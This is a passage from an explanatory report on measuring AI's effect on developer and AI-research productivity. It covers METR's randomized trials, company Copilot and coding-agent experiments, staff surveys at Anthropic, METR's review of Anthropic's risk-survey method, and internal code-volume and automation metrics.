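TFD also roughly estimated what the trial would have found if no developers or tasks had been missing. It assumed that half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and that these resembled the ones with the highest speedups in the data. Under these assumptions, tasks would have taken about 20% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.25. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, including the one-hour threshold for separating tasks, and did not present the result as a best guess.

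The calculation is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on what the missing tasks were like. If they resembled the tasks in the trial, even a large number of them would not hide a dramatic speedup. But if many would have taken 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the true figure could be far above 1.25. There is no way to tell from the data which is the case, because tasks with such large speedups never entered the trial.

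### New ways to measure the speedup

In February 2026, METR listed six alternatives to its original design:

- shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that people would put up with working without AI
- records of real work, such as code repositories and transcripts of sessions with agents
- more carefully worded questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time
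- trials in which participants work on a task that the researchers choose
- tests of what AI agents can do on their own
- trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing

Randomly assigning whole developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would stop developers from holding back particular tasks. But more developers would refuse to join, because someone who dislikes doing half their work without AI is even less likely to risk doing all of it that way. The results would also be less precise, because researchers could no longer compare a developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it, and a few unusually fast programmers in one group could look like an effect of AI.

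Fixed tasks are a simpler solution to the problem of withheld work, because participants don't choose what they work on. But fixed tasks are less realistic. The first trial's main advantage over earlier experiments was that people worked on their own projects, where they knew the code and cared about the result. A task that suits every participant has to be one that nobody knows especially well, and the 2025 results suggest that AI helps more with unfamiliar work.

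METR has since tried a version of this design that also lets everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Each participant had eight hours of active working time.

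Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Unlike the earlier trials, the pilot used a task from AI research. Its time limit applied only to active human time, so minutes when only the agent was working didn't count.

The pilot's baseline is an older AI model, so 1.8 is only the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 and is not comparable with the 0.84 or 1.22 from the earlier trials. To find the total speedup from AI, METR would need a third group working without AI or a chain of comparisons with older models.

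The figure also depends on how performance improves over time. If people using Opus 4.6 made rapid progress early and hardly any in their last few hours, people using a slightly better model could reach the same result in half the time. The speedup would be 2 even though the finished programs differed very little. If progress were steady, the same speedup would mean a much larger difference in results after eight hours. Making a program run faster is also unusually easy to score, and a single task can't show whether Fable 5 helps as much with deciding which experiment to run.

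## Field experiments with coding assistants inside companies

METR's trials depended on developers who chose their own tasks and agreed to do some of them without AI. A company can mostly avoid this by randomly choosing which employees get a new tool first, then counting the work everyone does in their ordinary jobs. Nobody has to list tasks in advance, and the company's records include people who would never have volunteered for a trial. However, these records usually show how much people finished, not how long each task took, so company experiments measure output gains rather than task speedups.

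### From access to use

A company can randomly assign access to a tool, but some people with access won't use it. In September 2022, Microsoft invited about half of 1,746 developers to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing these early users with everyone else would reintroduce the selection effect that random assignment removes, because they may be unusually busy or keen. Researchers therefore compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not, and infer the effect of use from that difference.

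Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, did this for the Microsoft experiment by counting pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the project. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access completed 3.91% more of them. Their figures imply that, averaged over those weeks, take-up of Copilot was about 17.6 percentage points higher in the group with access. If access made no difference to people who never used the tool, the whole gain came from that 17.6%, so

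effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in take-up = 3.91% ÷ 0.176 = 22.2%

The division also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of access runs from 4% fewer pull requests to 11% more, while the interval for the effect of use runs from 21% fewer to 65% more. Even a large experiment can therefore produce an imprecise estimate when take-up is low.

The adjusted figure applies only to developers who tried Copilot because they were invited, and they may have had more to gain than the rest. It would also be wrong if users affected the output of colleagues who never used the tool, for example by submitting extra pull requests that those colleagues had to review. A manager deciding whether to offer an optional tool may care more about the 3.91%, which doesn't depend on the division or the assumption behind it.

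### Three experiments with early Copilot

Cui and colleagues combined the Microsoft experiment with two others, at the consulting firm Accenture and at a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments to decide whether to adopt Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 mainly suggested code as people typed. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, and employed two of the six researchers. The MIT GenAI Initiative funded two of the others.

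| Company | Dates | Developers analysed | Who got access | Change in pull requests from use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,521 | About half | 27% more | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture | Jul–Dec 2023 | 316 | 61% | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,030 | Everyone, in random order | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |
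| Combined | | 4,867 | | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |

The Microsoft figure here is higher than 22% because it covers a longer period and gives more weight to weeks when take-up differed most between the groups. The combined output gain of 1.26 gives more weight to the more precise experiments, so almost two thirds of it comes from Microsoft.

The intervals are wide partly because pull requests are infrequent. Before the experiments, developers averaged 0.86 a week at Microsoft and about 0.13 at Accenture. The experiments were also short. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers without Copilot had heard about such tools and were asking for access. METR later had a more serious version of this problem, with developers reluctant to work without AI.

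Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who stayed, Copilot users completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a gain of about a third. Cui and colleagues had to guess when some developers began using the tool, so they left this experiment out of their main result. Including it would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

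### Larger gains on set tasks

The best-known early estimate comes from a laboratory-style task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161. That is 56% less time, or a task speedup of 2.3 (confidence interval about 1.3 to 9).

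This task suited AI well because it was small and self-contained, required no knowledge of an existing project, and came with twelve automated tests to check whether the program worked. Pay rose from $20 for the slowest programmers to $160 for those who finished within half an hour, so participants had no reason to write code that was easy to maintain. On average, they guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, which was too low, whereas METR's developers guessed too high.

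Google's trial used a more realistic task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to a product. The engineers started from 474 lines of unfamiliar code in ten files and worked with the company's own systems. A randomly chosen half could use three AI features in Google's code editor.

The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes on the task, and those without it averaged 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, a task speedup of 1.27. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is not quite statistically significant. The researchers were Google employees testing Google's tools, and they acknowledge that this could have biased the study.

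### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

The large studies of coding agents provide weaker evidence because people chose when to start using the agents. Researchers usually compare the change in each person's output after they start with the change over the same months among people who haven't started. This accounts for fixed differences in skill, but if someone adopts an agent while starting a new project, it can't separate the effects of the two.

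Cui and colleagues analysed the same experiments both ways, and their results show how much the choice of method could matter. At Microsoft, the before-and-after comparison gave a gain of 8%, while random assignment gave 27%. At Accenture, the figures were 53% and 18%. Chance and differences in whom the two methods cover may explain part of these gaps, but no simple correction would convert one kind of estimate into the other.

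*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford led the analysis. The company supplied the data but took no part in analyzing it.

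The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. Little changed when the company announced the goal to staff, but each developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated a gain of a factor of 1.5 at the level of use they observed. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

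Developers may also have changed how they worked because the company was counting pull requests. He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces and found that the added pull requests were larger. They still regard the result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the company's rollout of two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They used the output of non-users to predict how many pull requests the engineers who adopted an agent in early January 2026 would have merged without one. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 15% to 34%. As a check, the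 researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect.

These engineers already had older forms of Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents, not the gain over working without AI. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they warn that this may have influenced the study. One finding favours Microsoft's own product, Copilot CLI. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used it and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers suggest that people may have used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's systems better.

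Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because engineers have more chances both to use an agent and to finish pull requests in weeks when they spend more time coding.

Companies that made the agent in the code editor Cursor their default merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies, according to a University of Chicago study covered by the trade publication LeadDev. The comparison included 24 companies with the agent and only eight without it.

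### The gain shrinks between code and finished software

Many of the differences between these results come from what the researchers measured. Suppose a developer spends a third of the week coding and AI makes coding 2.3 times as fast, as in Peng and colleagues' task. By Amdahl's law, the developer completes the same mix of work only 1.23 times as fast. The laboratory result and the 26% gain in pull requests could therefore both be right.

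Even within one experiment, different measures can give different results. Cui and colleagues' combined estimates were 26% more pull requests, 14% more commits (saved sets of changes) and 38% more builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program). Extra builds can mean more progress or more trial and error. At Accenture, builds nearly doubled, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at six stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Their paper provides the most detailed evidence on how gains change between writing code and releasing software, though it is not a company study. Research centres at Wharton and Chicago funded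 it. Microsoft supplied confidential data and employs Demirer and Musolff as paid research consultants.

| Measure | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from agents that a developer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Supervised agents multiplied the number of lines of code by more than eight but the number of releases by only 1.2. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in releases to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If the two contributed equally at the start and human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's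 output by only 26%.

The same pattern could appear if AI writes more lines to do the same job, so the elasticity is less certain than the decline. The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are more like full-time professionals.

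Demirer and colleagues consider their autocomplete estimate consistent with the earlier company experiments, but the agreement is loose. They found 36% more commits and 11% more pull requests, while Cui and colleagues found 14% more commits and 26% more pull requests. The two studies covered different groups of developers and used different averaging methods.

Finished software may also add little value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps released in major app marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

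### Seniority, old code and time to learn

Early assistants seemed to help junior developers most, but later studies don't consistently find this. In the Microsoft experiment, developers with less time at the company increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%, though the difference could be due to chance. The newer employees were also more likely to adopt Copilot. In Google's trial, senior engineers gained slightly more, but that difference could also be due to chance. A study by He and colleagues found no clear difference by seniority, while one by Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the largest gains among junior engineers and senior managers.

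One possible explanation is that autocomplete supplies code that a beginner wouldn't know how to write, while using an agent also requires the ability to divide up a job and judge the result. The percentages for managers are hard to interpret in any case, because people who write little code can double their output with a few extra pull requests.

The age of the code may matter more. He and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in newer codebases, especially those the company had created since 2022, with hardly any in its oldest ones. This fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced maintainers of projects about ten years old became slower. It also fits the large gain on Peng and colleagues' web server, which started with almost no code.

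Short studies may miss benefits that take time to appear. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) combined a randomized trial at Microsoft with a three-week diary study. Developers came to see AI tools as more useful and enjoyable, but did not trust the code more. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the number of pull requests these developers merged did not change significantly. In He and colleagues' study, developers doubled their output, but only after about nine months of use.

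AI models also improved during those nine months, so the later gains may not have come from practice. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release and found that their gains rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no similar rise. This suggests that better models explain much of the growth. However, the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice, because their records don't show which model each developer used.

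### Costs that appear in review

A pull request counts as output when it merges, but some of the work it creates falls to other people or comes later. At the company with the doubling goal, the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. A developer who had been spending 5 hours a week on review would now need 10 to review as carefully. The company avoided this by relying more on automated reviewers, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

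Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes or make more fixes after merging. This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but weaker evidence about whether code that works now will be hard to change in two years, or how well the staff still understand their own product. Developers also learn about a project by reviewing each other's changes, and they learn less when they approve changes without reading them closely.

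The earlier experiments give mixed evidence on quality. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the pull requests they examined after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture more builds failed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure quality and call it the most pressing open question. A rising approval rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers are becoming less thorough.

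### What company software work can show about research

Research at an AI company includes a lot of ordinary software work, and these studies are evidence about that part. Suppose a research team's code output rises by 24%, as at Microsoft, and its other work does not change. If code and other work matter equally and combine by the harmonic mean, as for the imaginary team with the coding agent, the value of the team's work rises by a factor of 2 ÷ (1/1.24 + 1), or 1.11. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research with fixed computing power would then be about 1.06 times as fast. If code output doubled instead, the value of the team's work would rise by a factor of 1.33, and research would be 1.17 times as fast.

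These multipliers are too low if AI also helps researchers choose experiments or interpret results, because pull requests don't measure that help. They may also be too low because much research code is new and short-lived, and AI seems to help most with new code. But they may be too high because product teams often know what they want to build, while researchers may start with a vague question. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered an experiment, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, to test whether AI helps less when people must work out the requirements from an interview transcript.

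Product bugs often lead to complaints or reversed changes, which company records can capture, but a bug in an experiment may produce a believable but wrong result. Researchers could build on that result for months while their count of merged pull requests keeps rising.

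## Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up

METR and Anthropic have asked researchers how much more they get done with AI, because researchers can report on parts of their job that counts of merged code leave out. Surveys are cheap, can cover models that the public can't yet use, and don't require anyone to give up AI. But respondents have to estimate how a month of work would have gone under conditions they did not experience.

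### What a respondent has to work out

Suppose a researcher spent last week like this:

| Work | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code for experiments | 10 | 30 |
| A dashboard for viewing results | 4 | 80 |
| Everything else | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 40 | 136 |

The researcher must guess the last column to say how much faster AI made them. People are bad at this. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' estimates of their own speedup were about 1.5 times the measured value. A researcher who overestimated by the same factor would guess 45 hours for the code instead of 30.

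The researcher must also combine different tasks into one number. The three task speedups are 3, 20 and 1, and their simple average is 8. That average gives four hours on a dashboard as much weight as 26 hours of other work. Dividing the total hours without AI by the total hours with AI gives 136 ÷ 40, or 3.4.

The dashboard accounts for most of the 136 hours, but nobody would have spent two weeks building it by hand. Excluding the dashboard, the researcher did 56 hours' worth of ordinary work in a 40-hour week, a speedup of 1.4 times plus whatever the dashboard is worth. An honest respondent could therefore answer 1.4, 3.4 or 8, even if they knew every figure in the last column exactly.

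### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to separate these answers in its survey of 349 people between February and April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed and three about value:

- how long the tasks they now do with AI would have taken without it
- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's
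- how many people with their skills and knowledge, but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI

METR defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value. METR also asked one of the value questions about three dates, and the median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 as a forecast for March 2027.

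METR had expected people to report larger gains in speed than in value, because AI lets them do extra tasks that wouldn't be worth the time by hand, and it was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. For example, someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speedup of 3.9, even if AI helps with nothing else. Either such tasks are rarer than METR thought, or many people already leave them out when asked about speed.

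Answers to the two value questions also differed noticeably, though they should have been consistent. A person who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value without AI. Some forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, extrapolate the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1, so a median of 1.4 gives them a starting value of 0.4, while a median of 2 gives 1.

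### How METR discounts the answers

METR checks whether the answers make sense and says how much it trusts them, but does not divide them by a correction factor. It removed 10 of the 359 responses because they contained several contradictions or impossibilities, such as working time that added up to 150% or more. Most of the main results do not depend on how strict this filter is, though the median for speed can change.

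METR then looked closely at seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions of AI agents' abilities did not match its own experience. One person seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this had raised the quantity of output more than its value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

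METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent offered 29% of their salary to keep it for a month, which suggests they find it useful. But METR had to use an AI model to estimate the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. An employee's offer is also a poor measure of output, because most of the benefit of extra output goes to the employer.

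Researchers' estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong. METR notes that the median of 1.3 for March 2025 fits what developers in its first trial believed about their own speed, but that trial measured a slowdown. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. The sample probably overrepresents people with strong views on AI, since they were more likely to reply. Heavy users of AI reported larger gains, which could mean that practice helps or that people who believe in AI use it more.

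### Anthropic's surveys, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times, with different questions and different groups of people.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 (average) |
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| February 2026 | 16 technical staff, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (median), ranging from 1.3 to 8 |
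| March 2026 | 130 research staff, on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 (median) |

The earliest of these, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), also drew on interviews with 53 of the respondents. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and reported getting 50% more done, up from 20%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including dashboards, extra documentation and small fixes that nobody would normally have had time for.

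If the percentages refer to output, about 16% of what the staff produced (27% of 59%) was work they would have skipped without AI. Excluding that work reduces the 50% gain to about 26%. The extra work was presumably worth something, so the gain in value would lie between those two figures, assuming the staff's other estimates are correct.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, with a top band for anyone who got more than 100% more done. Someone who slightly more than doubled their output would have ticked the same box as someone who increased it eightfold. About 14% of respondents chose that box, so the average depends on what number the company assigned to it. The survey also asked for each person's name, which may have discouraged employees from reporting that their employer's product didn't help them.

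The November figures come from the company's report on Opus 4.5. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the self-reports were inflated but thought they would imply dramatic acceleration if taken at face value. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave results from a more varied group that included infrastructure staff. The median was no higher than among heavy users of the previous model, probably more because the respondents were different than because progress was lacking.

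### The fourfold figure

In the March poll, Anthropic asked research staff how their output using Mythos Preview compared with their output using no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic thinks this plausibly indicates large gains but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

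In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees credited it with several major research contributions. When the company followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea, and staff had mistaken this for the model's own discovery.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that "4 times" could mean several things. It could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI helps as much as having four times the staff, which would be a smaller gain. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

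Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that the gain in the most demanding sense was a factor of about 1.55. If it really were 4, Redwood estimates that AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast. For this estimate, Redwood uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms. By the same formula, a labour speedup of about 5.3 times would double the pace of progress.

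Anthropic drew a very different conclusion from its survey, in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood's formula would turn a 40-fold gain into progress more than 5 times as fast. Anthropic may think labour matters much less to progress than Redwood does, or it may doubt that its employees' answers measure labour in the sense Redwood's formula uses. Without knowing which, an outsider can't convert the fourfold figure into a research speedup multiplier.

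A later survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 59% of Anthropic staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The question covered only tasks that suit AI well, so these figures don't measure the speedup across a whole week's work.

### METR's review of the February evidence

Anthropic also asked the 16 people in the February survey whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It reported that none of them thought this more likely than not, and it relied heavily on this result to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

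In May 2026, METR published a critical *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The small sample was one of its lesser objections. A more serious one was that the lowest available answer covered any chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether everyone had put the chance at 45% or at 1%, and a 45% chance would hardly show that the risk was very low.

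The framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees on the form that it would use their responses to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people still gave answers above the lowest option, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but the follow-up could correct only misunderstandings that made the model look too capable.

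After the follow-up, four of the five said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic counted this person as agreeing with the rest, which METR described in its summary as treating a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared an updated review on that assumption.

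METR also disagreed with the inference from the survey, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. For example, AI might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only choose the overall direction. METR's later study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), supports this concern. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed most of the speedup to AI.

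Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied little on the survey and based its judgement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

### Better questions

A better survey would ask about the value of results and specify what working without AI means. It could ask, "Suppose your team had lost all AI models a year ago and had since got used to working without them. How many months would you need to produce results as useful as last month's? Give a low, a middle and a high estimate." The researcher with the dashboard could then answer a little over 1.4 months without having to decide whether the dashboard counts. The range between the low and high estimates would show how uncertain the researcher is.

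For questions about probability, METR recommends letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. It also recommends neutral wording, larger samples and reporting how long each respondent had used the model. Companies could test the wording by randomly giving different versions to different people. METR asked everyone all of its value questions, so some respondents may have adjusted their answers to keep them consistent.

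There is less agreement about whom to ask. METR suggests managers and people who study productivity, because they see the work of many employees and may be less attached to their own impressions. Redwood would prefer employees who understand the different meanings of a speedup, even if they are not a representative sample, and would like an outside organisation to question them. Seniority alone doesn't guarantee a useful answer, since a manager needs to know the work closely to improve on the researchers' own estimates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity at their firms over three years. Those firms are mostly unlike AI companies, and the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

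METR also proposes giving respondents a reason to answer carefully. They would name the payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, and some of them would then have to give it up. Asking employers the same question would come closer to measuring the value of the work.

None of these changes would show how accurate the answers are. That requires comparing self-reports with measured results from the same people on the same work. METR knew of only one study that had collected both, its own early-2025 trial, which used AI tools that are now well out of date.

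## What AI companies' own work records show

AI companies also keep records that don't depend on anyone's memory, such as logs of code changes, sessions with coding agents and use of computing power. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of the totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. Most of these figures measure how much activity there is or how much of it AI carries out, and neither is a research speedup multiplier.

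### Code volume

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The median productivity gain that its research staff reported in March was half as large. The company doesn't reward people for lines of code, so its engineers have little reason to inflate the count deliberately, but they may still write more code because it now takes less effort. Developers on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, made about one billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, an annual rate 14 times as high. It is very unlikely that their productivity rose that much.

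Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported from an Anthropic securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The earlier figure of 8 times is also a daily amount per engineer with 2024 as the baseline, but it covers merged code, while the later one covers "contributed" code, which may be a broader category. Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its code already differ in a similar way. The share was over 80% in May for lines merged into the main codebase, and 90% or more by its leaders' estimates, which include scripts and experimental code. If the third-quarter figure also includes these, part of the jump from 8 to 45 comes from a change of definition. If it doesn't, output per engineer rose by a factor of at least 5.6 in one quarter, after rising by a factor of 1.4 in the quarter before.

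Claude's share of the code provides a rough check on these figures. If Claude wrote 80% of the code in the second quarter, when the total was 8 times the 2024 level, the remaining code was 1.6 times that level. If it wrote 90% of a 45-fold total, the remaining code would be 4.5 times the 2024 level, which seems high for engineers who now mostly direct and review. A share of about 96% would keep the remaining code at 1.6 times, and this is possible because the filing says only "over 90%". Still, it would be unwise to treat 8 and 45 as points on the same trend without knowing how each was defined.

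Even if they do match, each line of the extra code probably adds less value than before. Under the same assumptions by which an eightfold rise in code made research 1.8 times as fast, a 45-fold rise would make it 2.8 times as fast. That is more than the roughly twofold speedup that, according to Lorica, METR found on well-defined tasks at Anthropic.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to the speedup. If people write as many lines as they used to and AI adds nine times as many, AI's share is 90% and total output is ten times as high. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that a 90% share would raise engineers' productivity by much less than a factor of 10, and probably by less than a factor of 2, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code.

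The value of the extra lines also depends on their quality. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Human review has become a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes. Anthropic estimates this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

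### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July work logs, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

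The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without people. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, it completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, compared with under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

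The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. The index counts only tasks where Claude's part has passed a certain level, so the share rises sharply if Claude's part in many tasks grows slowly but passes that level within the same few months. The share also depends on how the categories are weighted. If Claude leads a quarter of them, those might be quick jobs that take up a tenth of staff time, or frequent ones that make up half of all tasks. A Claude model that rates the work from written records may also miss what people contributed in conversation, such as the decision to try an idea.

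Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is compatible with almost any modest speedup. For a team whose work would need 100 hours without AI, the figure means that Claude now leads the part that would have needed 26 hours, and people supervise it.

| Hours spent supervising Claude's part | Hours spent on the rest | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, because its mistakes are hard to find | 74 | 114 | 0.88 |
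| 26 | 74 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 74 | 77 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 37, because AI also helps here | 40 | 2.5 |

The last row shows why the headline share can also understate AI's effect. Most of the benefit comes from work that Claude doesn't lead, and Claude collaborates on most of that work at Anthropic.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure for another reason: AI also changes which work a company does.

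### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic also tests each new model on the same goal, so gains can't come from doing more low-value work. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

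The factor of 52 measures how much faster the program runs, not how much faster the research gets done. If the original code took 100 minutes to run, the human's version would take 25 minutes and Claude's just under 2. The human would have saved 75 minutes of computing and Claude 98, a smaller difference than 4 against 52 suggests. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. To calculate a task speedup, the company would have to measure how long Claude takes to reach the human's factor of 4. METR's pilot compared two models in this way on a fixed research task.

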